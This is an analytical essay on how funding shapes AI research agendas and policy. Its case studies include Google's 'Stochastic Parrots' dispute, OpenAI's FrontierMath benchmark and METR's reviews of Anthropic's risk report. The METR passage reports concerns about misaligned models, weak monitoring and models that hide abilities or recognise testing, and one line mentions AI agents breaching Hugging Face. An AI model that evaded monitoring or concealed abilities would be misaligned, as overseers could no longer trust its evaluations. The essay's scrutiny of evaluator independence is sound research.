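A funder can change what people know without altering any findings, by paying for research on some questions and not others. This can do more damage than a biased result, because a sceptic can repeat a flawed study, but few people will notice if nobody studies, for example, whether chatbots are addictive. Measuring this influence means counting the studies on each question, then estimating what researchers would have studied with different funding.

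### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers by topic for five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used a keyword search followed by an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 about safety or reliability. The model assigned each of these to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

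The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which here means making a model behave as people want before its release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with harms that arise when models are in use, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion". The table shows the results as a share of each group's papers, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

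| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Inaccurate answers | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and audits | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of these | 4% | 6% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, but universities do too. The gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two topics, the figure for both groups is a little over 3%. Universities with medical schools have an obvious reason to write more about hospitals, and companies wrote relatively more about inaccurate answers, which annoy their customers.

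The method may also exaggerate the contrast. Each paper could have only one label, so a company's test for racial bias might count as testing rather than ethics. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT in March 2025, during the study period. According to a footnote, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' output (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

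A count of papers also can't show what companies study privately. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind now holds back some research for competitive reasons. Their own funding came from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which have all funded work on technology's effects on society. By the standard the researchers apply to companies, this funding may have influenced their own choice of topic.

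An earlier study by Nur Ahmed and colleagues had a similar result. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) found that most AI firms published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, although industry dominated conventional AI research. This is consistent with the 16% in Strauss and colleagues' footnote, because that figure also includes alignment and testing.

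The other is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), the analysis by Abeba Birhane and others that also counted corporate ties. They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded the reasons each gave for its work. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The merits they claimed were mostly performance, efficiency and novelty. Companies and academic engineers both value those qualities, and the study doesn't show whether either group adopted them from the other.

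### What citations can and can't show

Companies could also steer a field indirectly, if other researchers build on the work they pay for. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, published in December 2025, examined this using 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers funded by governments or non-profits and 10 for papers that named no funder.

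The paper also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had "high citation impact", compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The citation threshold rises with the index, so a large group will usually get a lower percentage than a small one of equal quality. The medians are a better guide, because about five times as many papers had public or non-profit funding as had industry funding.

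Industry-funded papers also cite other industry-funded work about two percentage points more than average. The paper calls this insular, but the other two groups showed an even stronger preference for citing work from their own group. The "recency bias" in the paper's title is small too. Works cited in industry-funded papers were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years in unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

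It would be more informative to check whether academics moved to a subject after companies began publishing on it, and which subjects they left, than to count citations. High citation counts don't show that companies chose the field's questions. People cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a programming library, because they used the software, and they cite some papers to criticise them. Company-funded papers may also be highly cited because companies fund researchers who were already well known.

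### Philanthropy and the safety agenda

The same questions apply to Coefficient Giving, whose staff expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It has influenced research topics for a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford thought that aligning a superhuman AI was extremely hard and that progress might suddenly accelerate. Campos and Schiff describe how a less pessimistic group gained influence in 2015 and 2016. Its members expected slower progress, which would let researchers learn from experiments on existing systems and work closely with companies. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker, was one of the group's leaders, along with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

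Karnofsky's programme then paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff write that this let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways. They explain that outsiders find those preferences hard to challenge because nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevented, the way a malaria charity can count deaths. Grantmakers therefore judge applications partly by their own theory of what will happen. Yet the funder also supported both of the older institutes, so it didn't simply withhold money from people who disagreed. Experiments on real models also became more attractive as the models improved, regardless of funding.

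Coefficient Giving itself takes credit for some of the field's agenda. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger whether safety groups such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and he replied that this infrastructure "clearly would not". Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse a breach of the software hub Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026. If Berger is right, his organisation had a large selection effect, and in this case probably a useful one.

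He could also be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, since a government institute or a company might have taken up the same work. But Coefficient Giving's staff have acknowledged mistakes too. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), they write that they were slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that they were glad a smaller fund had already been paying for some of it.

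They also say that Good Ventures sometimes declines grants they consider outstanding, for example to conservative policy groups. Partly for this reason, they estimate that they can offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. That estimate appears in an appeal to donors, so it may be too high. But it implies that one couple's preferences, as well as the merits of the applications, help decide which subjects get studied.

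*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a field with a single dominant funder tends to develop a "party line", and that several independent funders would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Coefficient Giving has begun to draw on more donors. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the money it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But the same staff advised on that money too.

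### Who says they go without

Campaigners for a pause in AI development complain most directly. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* calls movement-building "badly neglected", though it is also a request for money. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she broke with the largest funder in 2023. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025), she writes that the funder's staff gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and she accuses the funder of serving Anthropic. She offers no document or witness to support this accusation. An earlier appeal, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, said that the funder refused "for political reasons", which could mean Anthropic or, just as easily, a dislike of protests.

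Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but a denial proves little. The funder's staff have also said that outsiders usually guess wrongly about why it rejects applicants, and that its grantees regularly propose rules that nearly all leading AI companies oppose. The claim about grantees is easier to check. Grantees have also criticised Anthropic by name. The Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from the funder, organised the November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

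Open Philanthropy also refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for rules on advanced AI. It told the group that money for lobbying was scarce and that it doubted the group's political skills. This suggests that a general wariness of lobbying, rather than favour to Anthropic, could explain why it refused to fund PauseAI US. But the Center for AI Policy also wanted rules that would have bound Anthropic, so its rejection is consistent with both motives. The letter contained no scores either, and outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy was equally demanding of research groups.

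Elmore has said that PauseAI US gets support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Anthropic investor. So investing in Anthropic doesn't always stop a donor from funding people who want to halt its work.

Researchers on labour and discrimination, such as Gebru, apply the distraction argument to donors' budgets. The successes that Coefficient Giving lists in its appeal include tests for biological and cyber risks, data on AI progress, security for AI chips and training for safety researchers, but nothing on labour or discrimination. The programme's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, so leaving those subjects out isn't capture. Its funding could still draw people away from them. A computer science student who can get a paid fellowship in alignment, but not one in labour rights, may end up in alignment without a strong view about extinction.

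### Other reasons why topics and funders match

Researchers may look for funders who already share their interests. Coefficient Giving reports, citing the programme's own figures, that 80% of alumni of MATS, a training programme it supports, go on to work in AI safety and security. Many of them would probably have done so anyway, since people who apply are usually already interested in the field. To estimate the programme's effect, someone could compare what applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed were working on three years later. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second were in safety, the programme would have raised the share by about ten percentage points.

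Companies may study alignment because they have the models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the data, computing power and engineers needed for the most advanced AI have moved from universities to private laboratories. This access is a good explanation for the companies' work on training methods but a poor one for their silence about harms in use. Companies also hold the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, so if access decided the topic, they would lead research on those harms.

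Strauss and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits keeps such research private, since detailed records could reveal bias or manipulation. Companies' duties to protect their users' conversations would have the same effect. A company could address both concerns by letting outside researchers study the records under strict privacy rules, with legal protection for what they found.

Topics also follow the technology. Nobody could study flattery by chatbots until chatbots began to flatter people. Campos and Schiff report that after ChatGPT appeared, the existential-risk community and its main funder both turned sharply towards policy. Both may have been responding to ChatGPT. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* provides some support for this, as it found that papers cited the same four main fields whoever had funded them. The ten fields that industry-funded papers cited most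 accounted for 77% of those papers' citations and 72% of unfunded papers' citations, so industry-funded research was only slightly narrower. However, broad fields can hide large differences. Computer vision, for example, might include both a study of surveillance and a study of better face recognition.

### Before and after a funder arrives or leaves

A better test would follow the same research groups as their funding changed. If a funder influences topics, its grantees' topics should move towards its interests after the funding starts, or away from them after it ends, by more than those of similar groups do over the same period.

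The collapse of FTX is a tempting candidate. Its charitable foundation began giving large sums to existential-risk work in early 2022 and stopped that November, when the company went bankrupt. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, so it is closer to an accident than an ordinary decision to end a grant. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Match groups that FTX funded with groups of similar size, age and subject that it didn't fund.
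2. Choose the topic categories in advance, including some for work that FTX favoured more than other donors did.
3. Have people who don't know the funding history sort everything the groups produced from 2020 to 2025, including forum posts and job advertisements, which change sooner than published papers.
4. Check that the two sets of groups were moving in the same direction before FTX arrived, then compare how they changed after it left.

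Suppose, with invented numbers, that FTX funded 30 groups of equal size and that 12 of them (40%) worked on forecasting AI progress. After FTX collapses, six of the forecasting groups close, leaving six out of 24, or 25%. Among 30 similar groups without FTX money, nine (30%) work on forecasting. Two of those close, leaving seven out of 28, also 25%. Forecasting has fallen by 15 percentage points among the FTX groups and by five among the others. The five-point fall may reflect a general loss of interest, which leaves ten points as the estimated effect of losing FTX. The whole shift came from groups closing rather than changing subject, so asking researchers in a survey whether money had influenced them would have missed it.

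OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, which complicates the comparison. Comparing the two sets of groups removes ChatGPT's effect only if both reacted to it in the same way, and a young policy group probably reacted more than a mathematics institute. FTX's grants also lasted less than a year, which is hardly long enough to redirect a research programme. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse, which helped some of them but meant more competition for the comparison groups. A small difference between the two sets would therefore be weak evidence that funders don't matter.

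A smaller event may make a cleaner test. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the work. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum discussion of the exit, a commenter reports that the research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The commenter also blames the exit for lost funding for research on whether digital systems could be sentient, but calls that speculative.

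Good Ventures later became willing to consider work on digital minds again. If research on the subject shrank after Good Ventures left and recovered after it returned, while neighbouring subjects did neither, the pattern would probably not be a coincidence. However, Anthropic announced its own research on the welfare of AI models in April 2025, which may also have drawn people to the subject. The Navigation Fund took over support for insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities until the end of 2026, so research on that subject would show little effect even if funding matters a great deal.

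Researchers could apply the same test to company money. Data & Society received its last Microsoft grant in 2017, so they could compare its reports from before and after then with those of an institute that never had a Microsoft grant. A change at one institute would prove little, since a new director can also change its agenda. The gifts expected from Anthropic's staff from spring 2027 offer a more promising test, because they will reach many groups and researchers know roughly when they will begin. Researchers could classify what safety groups are working on now, before anyone knows which groups will get the money.

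## What happens when a finding threatens the funder

Counts of papers can't show what a company wanted changed, or why. Clashes between researchers and the companies that pay them sometimes can.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper on large language models with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from web text, and produce fluent sentences that people mistake for a sign of understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine and was investing heavily in larger ones.

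Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked for an explanation and said that without one she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. According to Time, Gebru says she was fired and Google says she resigned.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making large models more efficient. He also said that Gebru's team had submitted it for approval a day before the deadline and that reviewers needed two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, then a Google researcher, answered publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to an unusual standard.

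Three weeks later, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported, citing internal documents, that Google had been tightening its control over research for months. Google had introduced a review of "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Three employees said the policy began in June, before the dispute with Gebru. A longer version of the story, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists more of the topics, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. Such bias was a large part of what an ethics team might be expected to study.

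The manager who told authors to "strike a positive tone" added that they did not have to hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment. A company may reasonably check papers for trade secrets, but Google already had a separate review for that. These documents are still the best evidence in AI ethics that a funder tried to change what researchers said, because they contain the actual requests.

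Google failed to stop the paper, mainly because it did not employ everyone who wrote it. Bender and one of her students kept their names on it, and FAccT published it in March 2021 with a note that some of its seven authors had removed their names because their employer required it. By then Google had also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship just before the conference opened, but Young and colleagues list Google's sister company DeepMind among the 2021 sponsors.

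The dispute made the paper far better known than it would otherwise have been, but its effect on Google's other researchers is harder to judge. Anyone planning a similar paper had seen two team leaders lose their jobs, and might have chosen another subject without being told to.

### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics sold software that scores job applicants on how they play a set of games. In 2021 FAccT published an audit of it by Christo Wilson's group at Northeastern University. The audit found that the software met the American four-fifths guideline on selection rates. That result suited the company, so the dispute is over what would have happened if the software had failed.

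The company had several ways to influence the result. It helped fund the work, provided the source code and set the criteria that the auditors would apply. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, who was listed last, often the senior researcher's position. Young and colleagues doubt that the group would have submitted the paper if it had contradicted the company's claims. They also point out that Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Reviewers did not know who the authors were, and FAccT did not yet require full disclosure of funding during review, so the reviewers may not have known that Pymetrics had helped fund the work.

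In the published paper, the auditors called the project a "cooperative audit" and disclosed the funding and the limits on their work. They wrote that they had worked at arm's length with complete independence, and that Pymetrics had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not written or altered the audit's methods or results. Outsiders can't normally read a hiring company's code, and a company is unlikely to share it on terms it can't accept. An audit on the company's terms may therefore tell the public more than no audit would.

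This defence works better against the charge that Pymetrics changed the results than against the charge that it chose the question. The audit checked for bias against one protected group at a time. A program can pass that test and still be biased against people who belong to two groups, as this invented example shows.

| Applicants (100 in each group) | Selected |
|---|---|
| White men | 50 |
| White women | 50 |
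| Black men | 50 |
| Black women | 30 |

In this example, employers select 50% of men and 40% of women, so the program just passes the four-fifths test. It passes again on race, with 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants selected. But Black women are selected at only three-fifths of the rate for everyone else. Nothing suggests that Pymetrics' software did this. Still, an honest auditor can report a true result and miss the discrimination that matters most, because whoever paid for the audit set its scope.

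The company then told customers that its product had been "independently audited". Young and colleagues object that the paper itself cites a definition of an external audit as one done by people without privileged access or formal ties to the company. They also mention that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, presented research from the non-profit Cortico and an MIT laboratory to Congress as independent evidence while Twitter was working closely with both. Both companies claimed more independence than the arrangements could support, and they made those claims to people who were unlikely to read the disclosures.

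### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it had created for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI used the result in its marketing.

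In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought the arrangement to wide attention. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email, and many assumed that no AI company would see their work. Some probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, but they had given one company a good way to measure its progress.

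According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems that an AI company was paying. OpenAI therefore required only some of the secrecy, and the rest was Epoch's own failure. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in reply to the LessWrong post that Epoch should have insisted on openness with the mathematicians.

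Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems. Several readers objected that even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could test one experimental model after another on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score, while its competitors could not. The 50 withheld solutions were meant to guard against this. Besiroglu wrote as if that set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for OpenAI's 25% score until it had finished.

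Fifty problems are also too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points from repeated testing, though a model that had memorised the other answers would stand out. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on 95% of random sets of 50.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's own figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and that the set of problems had changed, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. Still, Epoch was willing to publish a result that threatened its funder. OpenAI kept hiring Epoch afterwards. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two more FrontierMath projects for the company in 2026, one of them an audit of the data.

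It is less clear how much Epoch depended on OpenAI, because that page gives amounts for donations but not for company contracts. A commenter on LessWrong put the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. The higher figure is about 4% of the $48 million Coefficient Giving has granted Epoch since 2022, but nearly half of the $4.1 million grant Epoch received in April 2024. The 2024 grant is a better guide to Epoch's position when it was building the benchmark.

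Epoch AI now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data access, and it states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors may have distorted scores more than any favour to OpenAI. Epoch also discloses that it has another financial interest, because it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

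### METR and Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophe from its own models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected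 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes in response to the company's comments but did not alter any conclusion. The timing counts in METR's favour, because the review appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been expensive.

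But METR had agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. It had done the same in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, on whether models could automate research (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

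This pattern could mean that the risk really was low and Anthropic argued for it badly, or that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning but not its headline conclusions. Seeing METR reject a headline conclusion would help to distinguish these explanations, and in November it came closer to doing so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

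A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how little outsiders can check. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster, which may well be true. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know they are relying on METR's word.

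The newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR was too close to Anthropic to judge it. METR turns down companies' cash but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of their employees. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can throw METR out if it does not "play nice".

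Even after METR's criticism in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to give METR employee-like access. Gyges could answer that Anthropic chose METR because METR's criticism did no harm, so we can't tell from the proposal whether METR is independent.

A single critical report is weaker evidence of independence the more likely a compromised evaluator would be to write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would publish a review like the October one 60% of the time, and that an evaluator anxious to keep its access would do so 30% of the time, because some criticism makes it look credible. If the odds that the evaluator is independent were even beforehand, the review would raise the chance to about 67%. From the same starting odds, a report rejecting the company's conclusion would raise it to 91% if an independent evaluator were ten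 times as likely to write one, but an honest evaluator can't write one when the company is right.

An evaluator's independence can also vary from one job to the next. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text. METR's criticism in October does not make that summary more independent. The criticism also contained little that Anthropic had not conceded, since the limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the possibility that models have hidden abilities or recognise when they are being tested.

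### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can still put pressure on critics who refuse its money. In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring its business to raise money more easily, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing the company. Its lawyers used the case to subpoena non-profits that had criticised OpenAI. That October, NBC News counted at least seven such non-profits.

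Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a three-person group that campaigns for AI regulation. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a demand from OpenAI that covered his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked his group to identify every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Calvin and Johnston both campaign against OpenAI, so they had reason to make the demands look as bad as possible.

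Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics, and Kwon said that anyone who steps into a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. This is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode who paid for its work, but a poor one for demanding its messages about a state bill. It also doesn't explain the subpoena to the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

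Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over his private messages and that OpenAI never replied. The bill became law and both groups kept criticising the company, so if OpenAI meant to silence them, it failed. But sending a subpoena costs a company with a large legal department almost nothing, while a group of three that receives one has to find a lawyer and set other work aside. That might lead a smaller or more nervous group to avoid criticising OpenAI and focus on another target.

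### What famous cases leave out

All these disputes became public because somebody talked or published a document. Reuters relied on Google employees who described an internal policy. Many researchers can't speak so openly. Young and colleagues explain that people who study technology companies often sign non-disclosure agreements to get access, and that these agreements leave gaps in the published record. A company that persuades a researcher to drop a project before the first draft may leave no trace.

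Newspapers also have no reason to report that a company approved a critical paper without changes. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 papers, managers ask for softer wording in 50, and three of those cases reach the press. Counting only the reported cases would put the rate of interference at 0.3%, when it is really 5%, while someone who remembered only the scandals might think it happened to nearly every paper. The three cases that Reuters found at Google are a minimum, and they are little help in estimating how often managers intervened.

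Tolerance of criticism is just as hard to interpret. In October 2026 Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including that it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's long reply, in which he called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticised. He admitted some mistakes and listed decisions that he said had cost the company money, such as its strict filters against biological weapons.

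This was a much better way to treat a critic than sending a subpoena, and Mowshowitz praised it. But praising Calvin was easy for Anthropic, whereas restoring the commitment could have forced it to stop work on a valuable model. Amodei defended dropping the commitment, saying the company needed the flexibility.

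## How to judge influence on law and policy

The people who fund AI research also try to influence the laws that govern AI. It is harder to work out what any one funder changed in a law than in a paper, because more people help write a law and nearly all of them have an interest in the result. Accusers often show only that a donor paid someone close to a bill, and leave readers to assume that the money changed it.

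### Fellows in congressional offices

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main deputies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

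Open Philanthropy was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows. Horizon argues that its programme is needed because lawmakers keep failing to understand new technology. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy had published a good deal about the influence that Lazzaro called covert. On its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, it invited applications for its own fellowship and listed congressional offices among the possible hosts. It also posted the cost of the 2022 group, $2,869,940. (The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Horizon's seed funding at $2.9 million, which may be the same money, so adding the two figures could count it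 twice.) Still, a voter who called a senator's office would not have known who was paying the adviser.

The tie is well established, and Lazzaro explains that a 1970 law allows it. Blumenthal's office had a possible conflict of interest, which would be serious if the fellow still held OpenAI equity. But a list of placements can't show that a fellow changed a bill. Senators choose whom to host, and a senator already worried about catastrophe would be more likely to want an adviser who shared that worry. A better test would compare the bills sponsored over the next two years by senators who asked for a fellow and got one with those sponsored by senators who asked and didn't.

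Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. An adviser inside the office may be more effective than a lobbyist outside it, so spending alone doesn't show who had more influence. But Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law, so the fellows can't have secured the result that critics feared most.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

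Politico made a more specific claim that December, in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. It reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that advises the US government on defence and much else, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which made developers of the most powerful models report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used Politico's report in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

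Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress six weeks earlier. That is consistent with RAND having shaped the order, but the official may have been describing ideas the White House had already accepted. Even so, written drafts are much better evidence of influence than a fellow's job title.

The evidence that the donor's money bought this influence is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, according to the letter. But Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* page dates $10.5 million of that to October, the month President Biden signed the order. RAND may have known that gift was coming, but the gift can't have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist at the centre of the story, had worked together at the White House before they joined RAND, as VentureBeat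 noted. Their former colleagues might have asked for their help whoever was funding RAND.

Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic, as a member of the trust that helps to oversee the company. Cruz wrote as if Matheny were still a member, but he had stepped down in December 2023. However, he was a member during the relevant period, when RAND was working on the order. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

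Critics on the left said that the network pushed present harms aside. Cruz made almost the opposite complaint, that the order defined harm so broadly that officials could use it to police speech. The order's text supports him at least on the breadth, because it has separate sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. RAND may have added duties on catastrophic risk without removing anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it produced no lasting shift in either direction.

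Politico's next report, *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying* (February 2024), covered groups that had begun to lobby Congress directly. Open Philanthropy declined to fund one of them, the Center for AI Policy. The term "billionaire-funded" is too loose to show that the lobbyists had the same funder or plan.

### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane and colleagues looked more widely for capture by companies across the United States, Britain and the European Union. They sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evading the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

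They drew 25 of their 100 news articles at random from a collection that experts on capture had built during their discussions. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods around four events: the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A search returned 24,629 results, from which the team kept Reuters articles with at least one of 17 terms in the title, then chose the relevant ones by hand. Ten of the terms were company names, "Musk" or "CEO".

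The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts shared but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the "revolving door" between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The 249 cases combine the two sets, so the total partly reflects what people who study capture find worth sharing. It also doesn't measure how often companies lobby, because most lobbying never makes the news.

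Members of the research team, who knew what the study was about, labelled the articles. When two of them disagreed, they discussed the article and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence didn't support. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that someone outside the team, such as a company lawyer or an economist, would have applied the same labels.

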